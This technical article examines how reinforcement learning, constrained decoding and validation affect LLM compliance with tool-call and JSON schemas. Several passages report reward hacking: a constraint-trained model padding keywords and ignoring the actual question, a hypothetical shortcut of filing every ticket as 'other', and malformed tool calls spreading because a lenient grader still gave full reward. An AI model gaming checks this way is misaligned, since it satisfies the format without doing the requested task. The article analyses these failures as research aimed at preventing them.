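A model that reads instructions too literally should leave out things the developer assumed it would do, while a model that tries to please readers should add things nobody requested. Sonnet 5 invented extra fields when calling Pi's edit tool, which literal reading does not explain. Pleasing a reader is not a convincing explanation either, because a person using Pi would gain nothing from a field such as `requireUnique` in a rejected call.

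## Can training restore compliance without losing agent skill?

Training can largely restore compliance in small models without losing agent skill, but nobody has tested this at the scale of a commercial agent. Reinforcement learning on schemas or explicit constraints made small models much more compliant and mostly left their other abilities intact. In a 27-billion-parameter agent, malformed tool calls stopped becoming more common once a single one removed the whole reward, and agent scores still rose. The clearest drawback came from rewarding only compliance with the constraints, which led the model to neglect the request.

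If developers can restore compliance with little loss of agent skill, the original drop in compliance came from what the training rewarded and is not required for agent skill. Two earlier results suggest this, though neither concerns schemas. MathIF's format reward recovered most of the compliance that Qwen2.5-7B had lost, and Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored well on both constraints and preferences.

### Partial credit for a nearly valid object

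In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models directly on schemas. They collected 108,528 schema files from GitHub and a public schema store, kept the 40,706 that were valid and complete, and set aside 3,746 of these as a test called SchemaBench. The schemas average about 35,000 characters, so they are far harder than the support ticket. Some tasks require only a valid object. Others also require the model to follow a formatting rule in a field's description, or to insert a string full of special characters and escape it correctly. GPT-4o passed 61 percent of the tests overall, but only 37 percent of those on escaping.

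With schemas this hard, a pass/fail reward often teaches nothing, because every attempt fails. Lu and colleagues therefore scored each output by the share of its tokens that were correct. If the text did not parse, their validator split it at the error and scored what it could. The advantage of attempt $i$ among $K$ attempts is its reward minus the average reward of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

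Suppose a model makes three attempts at Dana's ticket, and all of them break the schema. The token shares here are invented.

| Attempt | Pass/fail reward | Advantage | Partial credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid except for `payments` as the category | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.45 |
| The same, with an invented field | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Turns into prose after the first field | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.45 |

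Partial credit pushes the model toward the attempt that came closest, but later in training it rewards valid outputs only slightly more than nearly valid ones. A missing brace may be one token in 20, so the broken object scores 0.95 and a valid one scores 1, although the software can use only the valid one.

The table shows the results, in percent, for two Llama models. The tool-calling scores come from the live part of BFCL, with each tool presented as a JSON Schema. The models also had to answer the mathematics and knowledge questions in JSON.

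| Test | Model | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Schema reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SchemaBench | 8B | 36.5 | 60.6 | 79.7 |
| SchemaBench | 3B | 28.5 | 56.5 | 72.5 |
| Tool calling | 8B | 24.1 | 52.7 | 70.1 |
| Tool calling | 3B | 35.7 | 64.1 | 57.0 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 8B | 95.9 | 89.5 | 90.9 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 3B | 81.0 | 82.9 | 84.2 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 8B | 71.8 | 67.0 | 70.7 |
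| Knowledge (MMLU) | 3B | 62.4 | 61.5 | 58.0 |

Both models gained more than 40 points on schemas and lost at most 5 on the other tests shown. The 8B model's gain in tool calling looks larger than it was, because the untrained model could barely use tools presented this way. The untrained model scored 53.6 in its usual format, the official tool-calling one, and the trained model scored about 16 points higher than that. For the 3B model, supervised fine-tuning worked better, probably because its training set included 50,000 tool-calling examples.

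Having the model write comments that reasoned about each field contributed more to the gains than partial credit did. In a shorter experiment with the 3B model, pass/fail rewards alone raised the SchemaBench score from 28.5 to 31.2, and partial credit raised it to 35.6. Pass/fail rewards combined with the comments raised it to 44.9. JSON does not allow comments, so a developer who copies this technique has to strip them before parsing.

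### Rewards for explicit constraints

A model may already be able to follow an instruction that it usually breaks. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave two models 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt instead of one, and the share of prompts with at least one fully compliant answer rose by more than 20 percent. Reinforcement learning can use these occasional successes as a training signal.

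The VerIF method uses code to check constraints on length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model to check the rest, such as style. The training data consisted of about 22,000 single requests in English, with an average of 6.2 constraints each, yet the gains carried over to system prompts. Training raised the score of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, from 33.2 to 54.7 percent on SysBench, a test of following system prompts.

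Pyatkin and colleagues started with a later version of Tülu 3 that had already been trained on preferences, then trained it on constraints that code could check. The table compares the two projects.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerIF, from the supervised version | 68.4 → 84.5 | Not reported | 7.9 → 22.0 |
| Constraint rewards, from the preference-trained version | 81.1 → 92.2 | 25.5 → 44.6 | 33.5 → 21.3 |
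| The same, with a preference reward added | 81.1 → 86.1 | 25.5 → 30 | 33.5 → 31.6 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that VerIF leaves general abilities unharmed. Their mathematics, knowledge and reading results support this, with changes between −0.4 and +4.6 points for the Tülu model. The AlpacaEval chat results are weaker evidence. VerIF raised the score and the other project lowered it, but the two models ended up at almost the same level, so VerIF may have done no harm there because its starting model was already weak at chat. The scores are only roughly comparable, since the two teams measured 7.9 and 12.4 for the same supervised model.

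In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and required at least 972 words, several keywords and some highlighted text. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold and never addressed the flower shop. A model rewarded only for meeting an output contract could take the same shortcut. For example, it could fit the ticket schema by filing every email under `other` with an empty summary.

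To prevent this, they added a score $S$ from a preference reward model to the constraint reward $V$:

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > \alpha \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le \alpha \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\alpha$ was 7, about the average score, so when $V$ is 1, a compliant answer earns 2 if it scores above 7 and 0.5 if it doesn't. This reward nearly eliminated the loss on AlpacaEval. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the resulting model as slightly weaker at following instructions, but it lost about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench, whose constraints were not in the training data. This is the best evidence here for a real trade-off, though it tests only one way of weighting the two rewards.

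VerIF improved compliance with most types of IFEval constraint, but not with rules about how an answer starts or ends, which are the closest to "return only the JSON". When Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on sentence limits of 20 to 40 and tested it on limits of 1 to 20, it did worse than a model trained on the tested range. Training on a range wider than the tested one worked about as well as training on the tested range, or better. By analogy, a developer should train on more varied schemas than the product needs.

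### Learning from failed attempts

When an instruction has many constraints, few attempts satisfy all of them. Averaging the scores for each constraint gives a usable reward but hides which one failed. For example, a ticket with an unwanted greeting and a ticket with the wrong category would both score two out of three.

*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different remedy, Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR). HiR takes a failed attempt, deletes the unmet constraints from its instruction, and adds the attempt with the edited instruction to the training data as a success. The attempt also stays in the data with its original instruction, as a failure. If the model writes "Here is the ticket:" before a correct JSON object, HiR rewards that text when the instruction omits "return only the JSON" and gives no reward when the instruction includes it. Because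 the two cases differ only in that rule, the model learns how the rule changes which responses are acceptable.

For each instruction, the model makes six attempts, and HiR replays two of the failures. Early in training, it favors attempts in which the model was uncertain, and later those that met the most constraints. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on IFBench rose from 26.2 percent to 31.1 with pass/fail rewards, 31.6 with averaged rewards and 35.8 with HiR. Across three models, scores on three tests of reasoning and knowledge changed by between −2.4 and +2.8 points, so compliance improved with little loss on those tests, none of which involved tools.

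### Exact arguments and repaired calls

Agent training can apply the same idea to tool calls by rewarding the arguments as well as the outcome. The 2026 recipes differ in how they treat an invented argument. Suppose the correct call to `file_ticket` has three arguments and the model invents a fourth, `priority`. *From Failure to Mastery* (2026) requires an exact match, so the call gets no reward. *Tool-R0* (2026) scores the argument names using F1, which combines precision (3 of 4) and recall (3 of 3) into about 0.86. It then compares values only for the names that match, so the invented argument lowers the reward only slightly. *Tool-R0*'s parser also accepts arguments placed outside the field meant for them.

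A reward that doesn't penalize unnecessary additions can teach a model to make many of them. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use chemistry tools. One version of the reward counted the necessary calls and did not penalize others. The model made 18.3 calls per question, when about three were needed, and in 97 percent of cases it ran out of calls before answering. Adding precision to the reward reduced the number to about three. The experiment concerned extra calls, but a reward that doesn't penalize extra fields has the same flaw.

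When an output fails a strict format check, the training harness in *T²PO* (2026) uses a looser parser to look for the action and run it, and subtracts a fixed penalty from the final reward. The model can still learn from the rest of the attempt.

A small penalty may not be enough, however. In the earlier example of four file edits, the call with an invented field got the same advantage as the clean ones under a forgiving harness. With a penalty of 0.1, the scores become 1, 1, 0.9 and 0. The clean calls now have an advantage of +0.65 and the malformed one +0.42. Training still reinforces the malformed call because the failed edit lowers the average. The penalty discourages it only when the other attempts mostly succeed. Poolside's Laguna recipe also applies a penalty of 0.05 to only the tokens of a step that caused a tool error, which avoids part of this problem.

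### Malformed calls that spread

The most direct evidence about forgiving rewards comes from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on software repair, command-line work and office tasks together. The language model that partly graded the office tasks gave too little weight to invalid tool calls. At step 93, one attempt earned full marks although the parser had rejected calls 90 times in 144 turns. Two steps later, rejected calls appeared in every office attempt in the batch and affected 94 percent of turns, and the reward then collapsed.

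The researchers made the grader require evidence from tools that had actually run. They also tried three further repairs, each time going back to an earlier copy of the model and keeping the previous changes:

| Change | Restarted from step | Next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 off the reward for each format error | 70 | Step 146 |
| Shorter responses, and at most 50 turns instead of 150 | 130 | Step 187 |
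| Attempt ends with zero reward at the first malformed call | 170 | None by step 270 |

This supports Ronacher's suspicion that tolerance during training lets format errors survive, although the parser here was strict. It rejected the calls, but the errors spread because the reward did not reflect the rejections.

The table does not isolate the effect of the last change, because the earlier changes were still in place. The final run was also stable for only 100 steps, compared with 76 and 57 for the two before it. But the model still became a better agent under the strict rule. Its average score on five agent benchmarks rose from 43.6 to 54.2 in this first stage and to 60.1 after a second stage with more tasks. Its score on one benchmark, which tests developing software features, fell from 37.9 to 28.6 in the first stage and recovered to 39.9 in the second, which included such tasks.

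### Training in several harnesses

Penalties teach a model only the format it practices. Poolside added examples from other harnesses to its training. In *OpenForge RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much such variety helps. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on everyday office tasks with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. One copy was trained only in ZeroClaw, a light harness that lets developers register tools directly, and another was trained in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. The table shows the percentage of tasks each completed on ClawEval, a test of similar office work.

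| Trained in | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harness | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| All three | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Training in ZeroClaw alone raised scores in the two unseen harnesses, by 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex. This is better than the worst household agents, which did no better or even worse under a regrouped schema after training. Training in all three harnesses raised the same scores by 9.5 and 20.3 points, so training in ZeroClaw alone produced about a third of that gain in OpenClaw and less than a quarter in Codex. The broader training also raised the score in ZeroClaw. But the copy trained in all three had practiced in every harness in the test, so its results do not show how it would do in a fourth.

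The choice of training examples has a similar effect. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) trained six Qwen3 models on three public sets of tool calls. Their reinforcement learning reward gave half its weight to correct arguments and penalized extra ones, but the results did not transfer reliably between sets. After training on one set, ToolACE, the 4B model's exact-match score on another, xLAM, fell from 76.6 to 41.4 percent, and the 32B model's fell from 78.3 to 57.0 percent. The 8B and 14B models improved slightly.

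The prompt format was the same throughout, so an unfamiliar format cannot explain the losses. Over half the ToolACE examples require no call, whereas every xLAM example requires at least one, so some models may have learned to avoid making calls. Training on a mixture of all three sets avoided the problem. With reinforcement learning on the mixture, every model beat its untrained version on every test. As with the harnesses, though, each test drew on a source also used in training.

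Mixing task types within each update also seems to protect tool use during training. *Maco-RL* compared updates that each used one type of task with updates that combined four. When single-type updates alternated, the model began to fail at using tools in the office tasks, and its reward there reached zero by step 25. With combined updates, the reward stayed stable. The researchers suspect that several updates in a row on other tasks had changed how the model used its tools.

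### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured how well a model follows rare, unseen schemas after large-scale agent training. SchemaBench tests unseen schemas, but on models of 3 and 8 billion parameters that had trained on other schemas from the same collection. Yu and colleagues tested unseen harnesses, but counted completed tasks rather than malformed calls. The parser rejections in *Maco-RL* came from calls to tools the model was training with at the time.

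Researchers could settle the question by giving two copies of a model the same agent training, mixing schema tasks into the second copy's training only, and testing both on unfamiliar schemas before and after. If the copies' agent scores matched but only the second kept to the schemas, the first would have lost compliance because its training left out schema tasks.

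## How far can software enforce a format?

Software can stop a model from writing a field that the schema doesn't list, and in Ronacher's tests this eliminated the invented fields. But enforcing the schema can't ensure that the values are right, and providers enforce only part of JSON Schema. Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether enforcement makes answers worse. The newest measurements suggest that asking for a format harms answers more than enforcing it does.

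### Blocking tokens one at a time

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software normally picks the next token from that distribution. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the schema before the choice:

1. Before generation starts, the software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that describes every text that fits the schema.
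2. While the model writes, the software tracks its position in the grammar, such as "inside an edit, with both fields complete".
3. It works out which tokens could come next in a valid text and sets the probability of all others to zero. This step is masking.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, picks a token, and returns to step 2.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write steps 3 and 4 as

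$$P_C(s_t \mid s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid s_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C(s_{<t})]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{s \in V_C(s_{<t})} P(s \mid s_{<t})$$

Here $P$ is the model's own probability for token $s_t$ given the earlier tokens, and $V_C$ is the set of tokens the grammar allows at that point. $Z_t$ is the total probability under $P$ of the allowed tokens.

Ronacher found that Claude's invented fields appeared just after the replacement text in Pi's edit tool, where the object should close. Suppose the model has written `{"oldText": "fee = 3", "newText": "fee = 4"` and its next token has these invented probabilities:

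| Next token | Before masking | Allowed? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `}` | 0.70 | Yes | 0.875 |
| Line break | 0.10 | Yes | 0.125 |
| `,` | 0.20 | No | 0 |

The schema permits only two fields, and both are complete, so the mask blocks the comma because it can't lead to a valid object. $Z_t$ is 0.8, and dividing by it gives the last column. One field earlier, after `oldText`, the mask would block the closing brace instead. If the schema had an optional third field, the grammar would allow both the brace and the comma, and the choice would again depend on the model.

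The grammar has to be built from the schema, because a general JSON grammar would allow the extra field. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compared the two kinds of grammar on 100 extraction tasks. For every model tested, the general JSON grammar did better than unconstrained output, and the schema's own grammar did better than both.

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) shows how much constrained decoding can add to training. On OpenAI's test of complex schemas, GPT-4 from June 2023 scored below 40 percent. A new GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to understand such schemas, scored 93 percent, and constrained decoding raised that to 100. The last seven points matter a great deal for an agent, because at 93 percent per call, only about 5 percent of 40-call runs would be free of errors.

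### Schemas that engines reject or only partly enforce

The 100 percent applies only to schemas the software accepts. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, January 2025) tested six constrained-decoding engines on thousands of real schemas. The table shows the percentage of schemas for which each engine produced a valid output.

| Engine | Function calls | GitHub, 10–30 fields | GitHub, 30–100 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
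|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 65 | 38 | 13 |
| Guidance | 96 | 86 | 69 | 41 |
| llama.cpp | 95 | 75 | 57 | 39 |
| XGrammar | 93 | 79 | 52 | 28 |
| Outlines | 95 | 59 | 29 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 29 | 12 | 9 |

The sixth engine, Gemini's, handled 86 percent of the function calls and 7 percent of the smallest GitHub schemas shown. These figures are not strictly comparable because the open engines all ran a very small Llama model, while OpenAI and Google ran their own models.

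Low scores had different causes. Outlines often ran out of time because it had 40 seconds to compile a schema and 40 to generate the output. OpenAI's interface rejected most of the larger schemas, but when it accepted one, the output was valid 92 to 100 percent of the time.

An engine can also accept a schema and enforce only part of it. Geng and colleagues checked the open engines for this with the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories. XGrammar let invalid objects through in 38 categories and Guidance in one. But Guidance refused to compile at least one schema in 25 categories, and XGrammar in three. A refusal is safer for the developer, who finds out immediately that the schema needs changing. These engines have been developed for nearly two more years since then, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

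Enforcing a format can speed up generation or slow it down, depending on the tool. On function calls, Guidance took 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 for the unconstrained model, because it can skip running the model for text that the schema fully determines. Outlines took 30.3 milliseconds per token, plus about 3.5 seconds to compile each schema.

Commercial providers still restrict what they enforce. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes strict mode as this same method applied to tool arguments. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* gives the limits for a single request:

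| Item | Limit |
|---|---|
| Tools in strict mode | 20 |
| Optional parameters, across all strict schemas | 24 |
| Parameters that allow more than one type | 16 |
| Time to compile the grammar | 180 seconds |

Each optional parameter roughly doubles part of the grammar, because the object may or may not contain it. A required parameter that allows `null`, like Dana's order number, counts toward the limit of 16 instead. Twenty tools with three optional parameters each have 60 in total, which is more than the two limits combined allow. Anthropic therefore advises developers to reserve strict mode for the tools where errors do the most damage. Ronacher presumes these limits are why Claude Code doesn't use strict mode.

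Anthropic doesn't enforce number ranges or string lengths during generation. Most of its programming libraries move these limits into the field's description, and some then check the finished output against the original schema.

Even with an accepted schema, the output may not fit if Claude refuses the request for safety reasons or reaches the token limit. The capitalization of a label may also differ from the schema. For example, "Conversation topic 3" may come back as "Conversation Topic 3" without any error. Software that compares labels exactly would then reject a value that strict mode allowed.

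### Valid objects with wrong contents

This object fits the schema for Dana's email, and all three of its values are wrong:

```json
{"category": "other", "order_number": "N/A", "summary": "Which of the two payments should we refund?"}
```

The category is just a default, the order number should be `null`, and the summary is a question to the customer. Without enforcement, the model might have asked that question in plain text and the parser would have reported an error, whereas enforcement could let it enter the queue as a ticket, where it might go unnoticed. OpenAI warned in 2024 that its feature doesn't prevent wrong values, and these were common in valid outputs on the Structured Output Benchmark. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls the concerning case for very small models "wrong answer, valid schema".

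Enforcement can also cause content errors. Anthropic's strict schemas must list every key an object may have. If a developer declares a field as a free-form dictionary, the Python and TypeScript libraries send it as an object with no permitted keys, and Claude can only return `{}`. When Sonnet 4.5 broke the reporting system, one symptom was an empty `post_body`. If the team had declared `post_body` as a dictionary and turned on enforcement, every report would have lost its filters. Anthropic's solution is to declare the field as a list of key-value entries.

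A constrained model can also get stuck repeating output that the format allows. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-32B in a competition to predict how human annotators would disagree. When they enforced the output format with vLLM, the model sometimes wrote line breaks until it reached the token limit, so they dropped the constraint. JSON allows any amount of whitespace between its elements, so the grammar never blocked the next line break.

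Masking could produce this failure in a model that strongly tends to open in prose. Suppose such a model gives "Here" a probability of 0.97, a line break 0.02 and an opening brace 0.01. If the mask blocks "Here", the probability of a line break rises to about two-thirds and that of a brace to one-third, and each further line break makes another more likely. A grammar that limited whitespace would prevent the loop.

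Ruiz and colleagues didn't use software to enforce their format, and it would have helped them little. On their hardest task, 86.2 percent of outputs complied. Most of the rest were valid JSON but failed because their 11 probabilities didn't add up to 1, which an ordinary schema can't require.

### Does enforcement make answers worse?

In 2024, Tam and colleagues argued in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions harm reasoning. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) puts the loss they found at 10 to 15 percent. Will Kurt replied for the makers of Outlines and, according to Geng and colleagues, blamed the losses on poor prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas.

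Geng and colleagues then tested three of the disputed tasks, using Kurt's prompts and Llama 3.1 8B. No engine lowered the score on any of them. With Guidance, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 80.1 to 83.8 percent, and the other two tasks improved by about three points.

They also described how masking could do harm in principle. A model might be about to answer "89,000" where the schema allows only digits. If masking blocks the comma, the model might write "890000" instead, which fits the schema but is the wrong number.

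The 2026 studies separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Lee and colleagues gave six open models identical prompts with and without constrained decoding, in 72 combinations of model, task and format. Structured output significantly changed accuracy in 39 of these, and in 36 of them the change already appeared when the prompt asked for the format without enforcement. On average, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and enforcing it by 1.6.

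Enforcing a format can still sharply reduce accuracy for a particular combination of model and format. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on competition mathematics fell by 59.4 points when the software enforced XML, but by only 2.7 points when the prompt merely requested it. When the software enforced JSON, the model's accuracy rose by 2.2 points.

Nguyen and colleagues go further and prove that enforcement can't lower accuracy under certain conditions. Let $Y^*$ be the correct answer in the required format. If the grammar allows $Y^*$, and the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same, then

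$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t^*} \ge P(Y^*)$$

where $Z_t^*$ is the value of $Z_t$ at each step along the correct answer. None of these values exceeds 1, so dividing by them can't make the correct answer less likely. If the model would write the correct edit 60 percent of the time, and the only forbidden tokens on the way are the comma's 20 percent, enforcement raises the chance to $0.6/0.8 = 75$ percent.

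The proof depends on how the researchers score answers. Nguyen and colleagues count "89,000" as wrong because it breaks the format, so enforcement that turns it into "890000" doesn't lower the score. When Lee and colleagues couldn't parse an output, they searched it for the answer, so a right answer in the wrong format could still earn credit, and enforcement could lose that credit. Nguyen's measure suits software with a strict parser, while a developer who is willing to clean up the output would be better served by Lee's.

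Nguyen and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of four names. One model reasoned freely, then a second model extracted the answer. Constraining the extraction step raised accuracy for all six Qwen models, by 2.8 to 5.8 points for plain-text answers and 1.1 to 2.7 for JSON. Most of the gain came from requiring exactly four letters rather than from enforcing the format. A developer can similarly restrict answers to a list of allowed labels, as Dana's schema does for `category`, but this helps only if the right answer is on the list.

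The proof doesn't cover constraints on the reasoning itself. Qwen3.5-4B averaged 71.6 percent when it had to reason inside a JSON field, and 86.9 percent when it reasoned freely and only the extracted answer was constrained. Four of the six models scored higher with free reasoning. The JSON objects were simple, with one or two fields, so the results may not carry over to long schemas.

OpenAI suggested in 2024 that developers add a field for reasoning to the schema. But Anthropic now warns that a field asking Claude for step-by-step reasoning can lead to a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

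### The end of forced tool calls

For years, developers could also get JSON from Claude by offering it a single tool and forcing it to call it. The newest models no longer support this. PHP Boy Scout's *The model that wouldn't be forced* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes software that had relied on this method for months. The software offered Claude a tool named `submit_response`, whose parameters were the fields of the desired answer. It never ran the tool, but read the answer from the call's arguments and then added a fake result, the word "recorded", to the conversation.

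With Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, the same request returns an error stating that the model doesn't support forced tool choice. The developer stresses that Anthropic's interface rejects the request before it reaches the model. The error therefore doesn't reflect how well the model follows instructions. Opus 5 and Fable 5 still accept such requests.

Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists the change among those that can break existing software, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms it for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

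For a real tool, Anthropic recommends naming the tool in the prompt, turning on strict mode and letting the model decide whether to call it. This guarantees the form of the arguments but not that the model will call the tool. The model did call it in both of the developer's trials, but relying on that would have meant keeping the fake tool and adding a retry loop. The developer instead chose schema-constrained output, which Anthropic recommends when the tool existed only to produce JSON. The request now includes the schema as an output format and no longer offers a tool. The new code is shorter and worked on every model the developer tested.

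Organizations that manage their own encryption keys can't use structured outputs with Fable 5.2, so Anthropic tells them to validate the output in their own code.

### Retries, pinned versions and regression tests

Developers can add three other safeguards, which work with or without constrained decoding:

| Safeguard | Prevents or catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Validation with retry | Broken syntax, schema errors and any rule the developer can program | Wrong values that pass every check, and errors the model repeats |
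| Pinned model version | Unannounced changes to the model | Changes to the provider's interface, the system prompt or the harness |
| Regression tests before an upgrade | Faults that appear on saved examples | Rare faults, and faults that need a context the examples lack |

Validation can enforce content rules that a schema can't express. For Dana's ticket, one line of code could check that any order number in the output also appears in the email. That would catch the invented "2291" and "N/A", but not a real number copied from the wrong place.

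Retrying doesn't help when the provider rejects the request itself. If it rejects a forced tool call, for example, the same error comes back every time, so the software should recognize such errors and stop retrying.

A developer can pin a version by requesting a dated release, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, so that the provider can't substitute a newer one. Pinning protects against changes like those in GPT-4 between March and June 2023. It wouldn't have helped Claude Code users in the spring of 2026, when the product changed while the models stayed the same. It also stops working when the provider retires the release.

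A pinned model can also behave differently for different customers. Fable 5.1 has a check that rejects some requests if the software has edited earlier parts of the conversation. Anthropic enforces it by default only for accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. A company that tests its product on an older account could see no errors while its new customers see many.

Regression tests run the new model on saved inputs before the switch and check whether its outputs meet the software's requirements. They are worth running even for upgrades that look simple. For example, Anthropic calls Opus 5 a drop-in upgrade for Opus 4.8 but lists two breaking changes. Fable 5.2 may keep reasoning even when prompted to answer directly, so a request with a low token limit can end before the answer begins. A test with production settings would probably reveal this immediately.

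Occasional faults are harder to find. Anthropic says Opus 5 can occasionally write a tool call as plain text when reasoning is turned off. If such a fault affected 1 percent of calls, 100 test runs would have a 37 percent chance of missing it ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$), and a developer would need about 300 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Even 300 fresh requests would have missed Pi's invented fields, so the test set should include saved transcripts of real sessions, especially ones where an earlier model failed.
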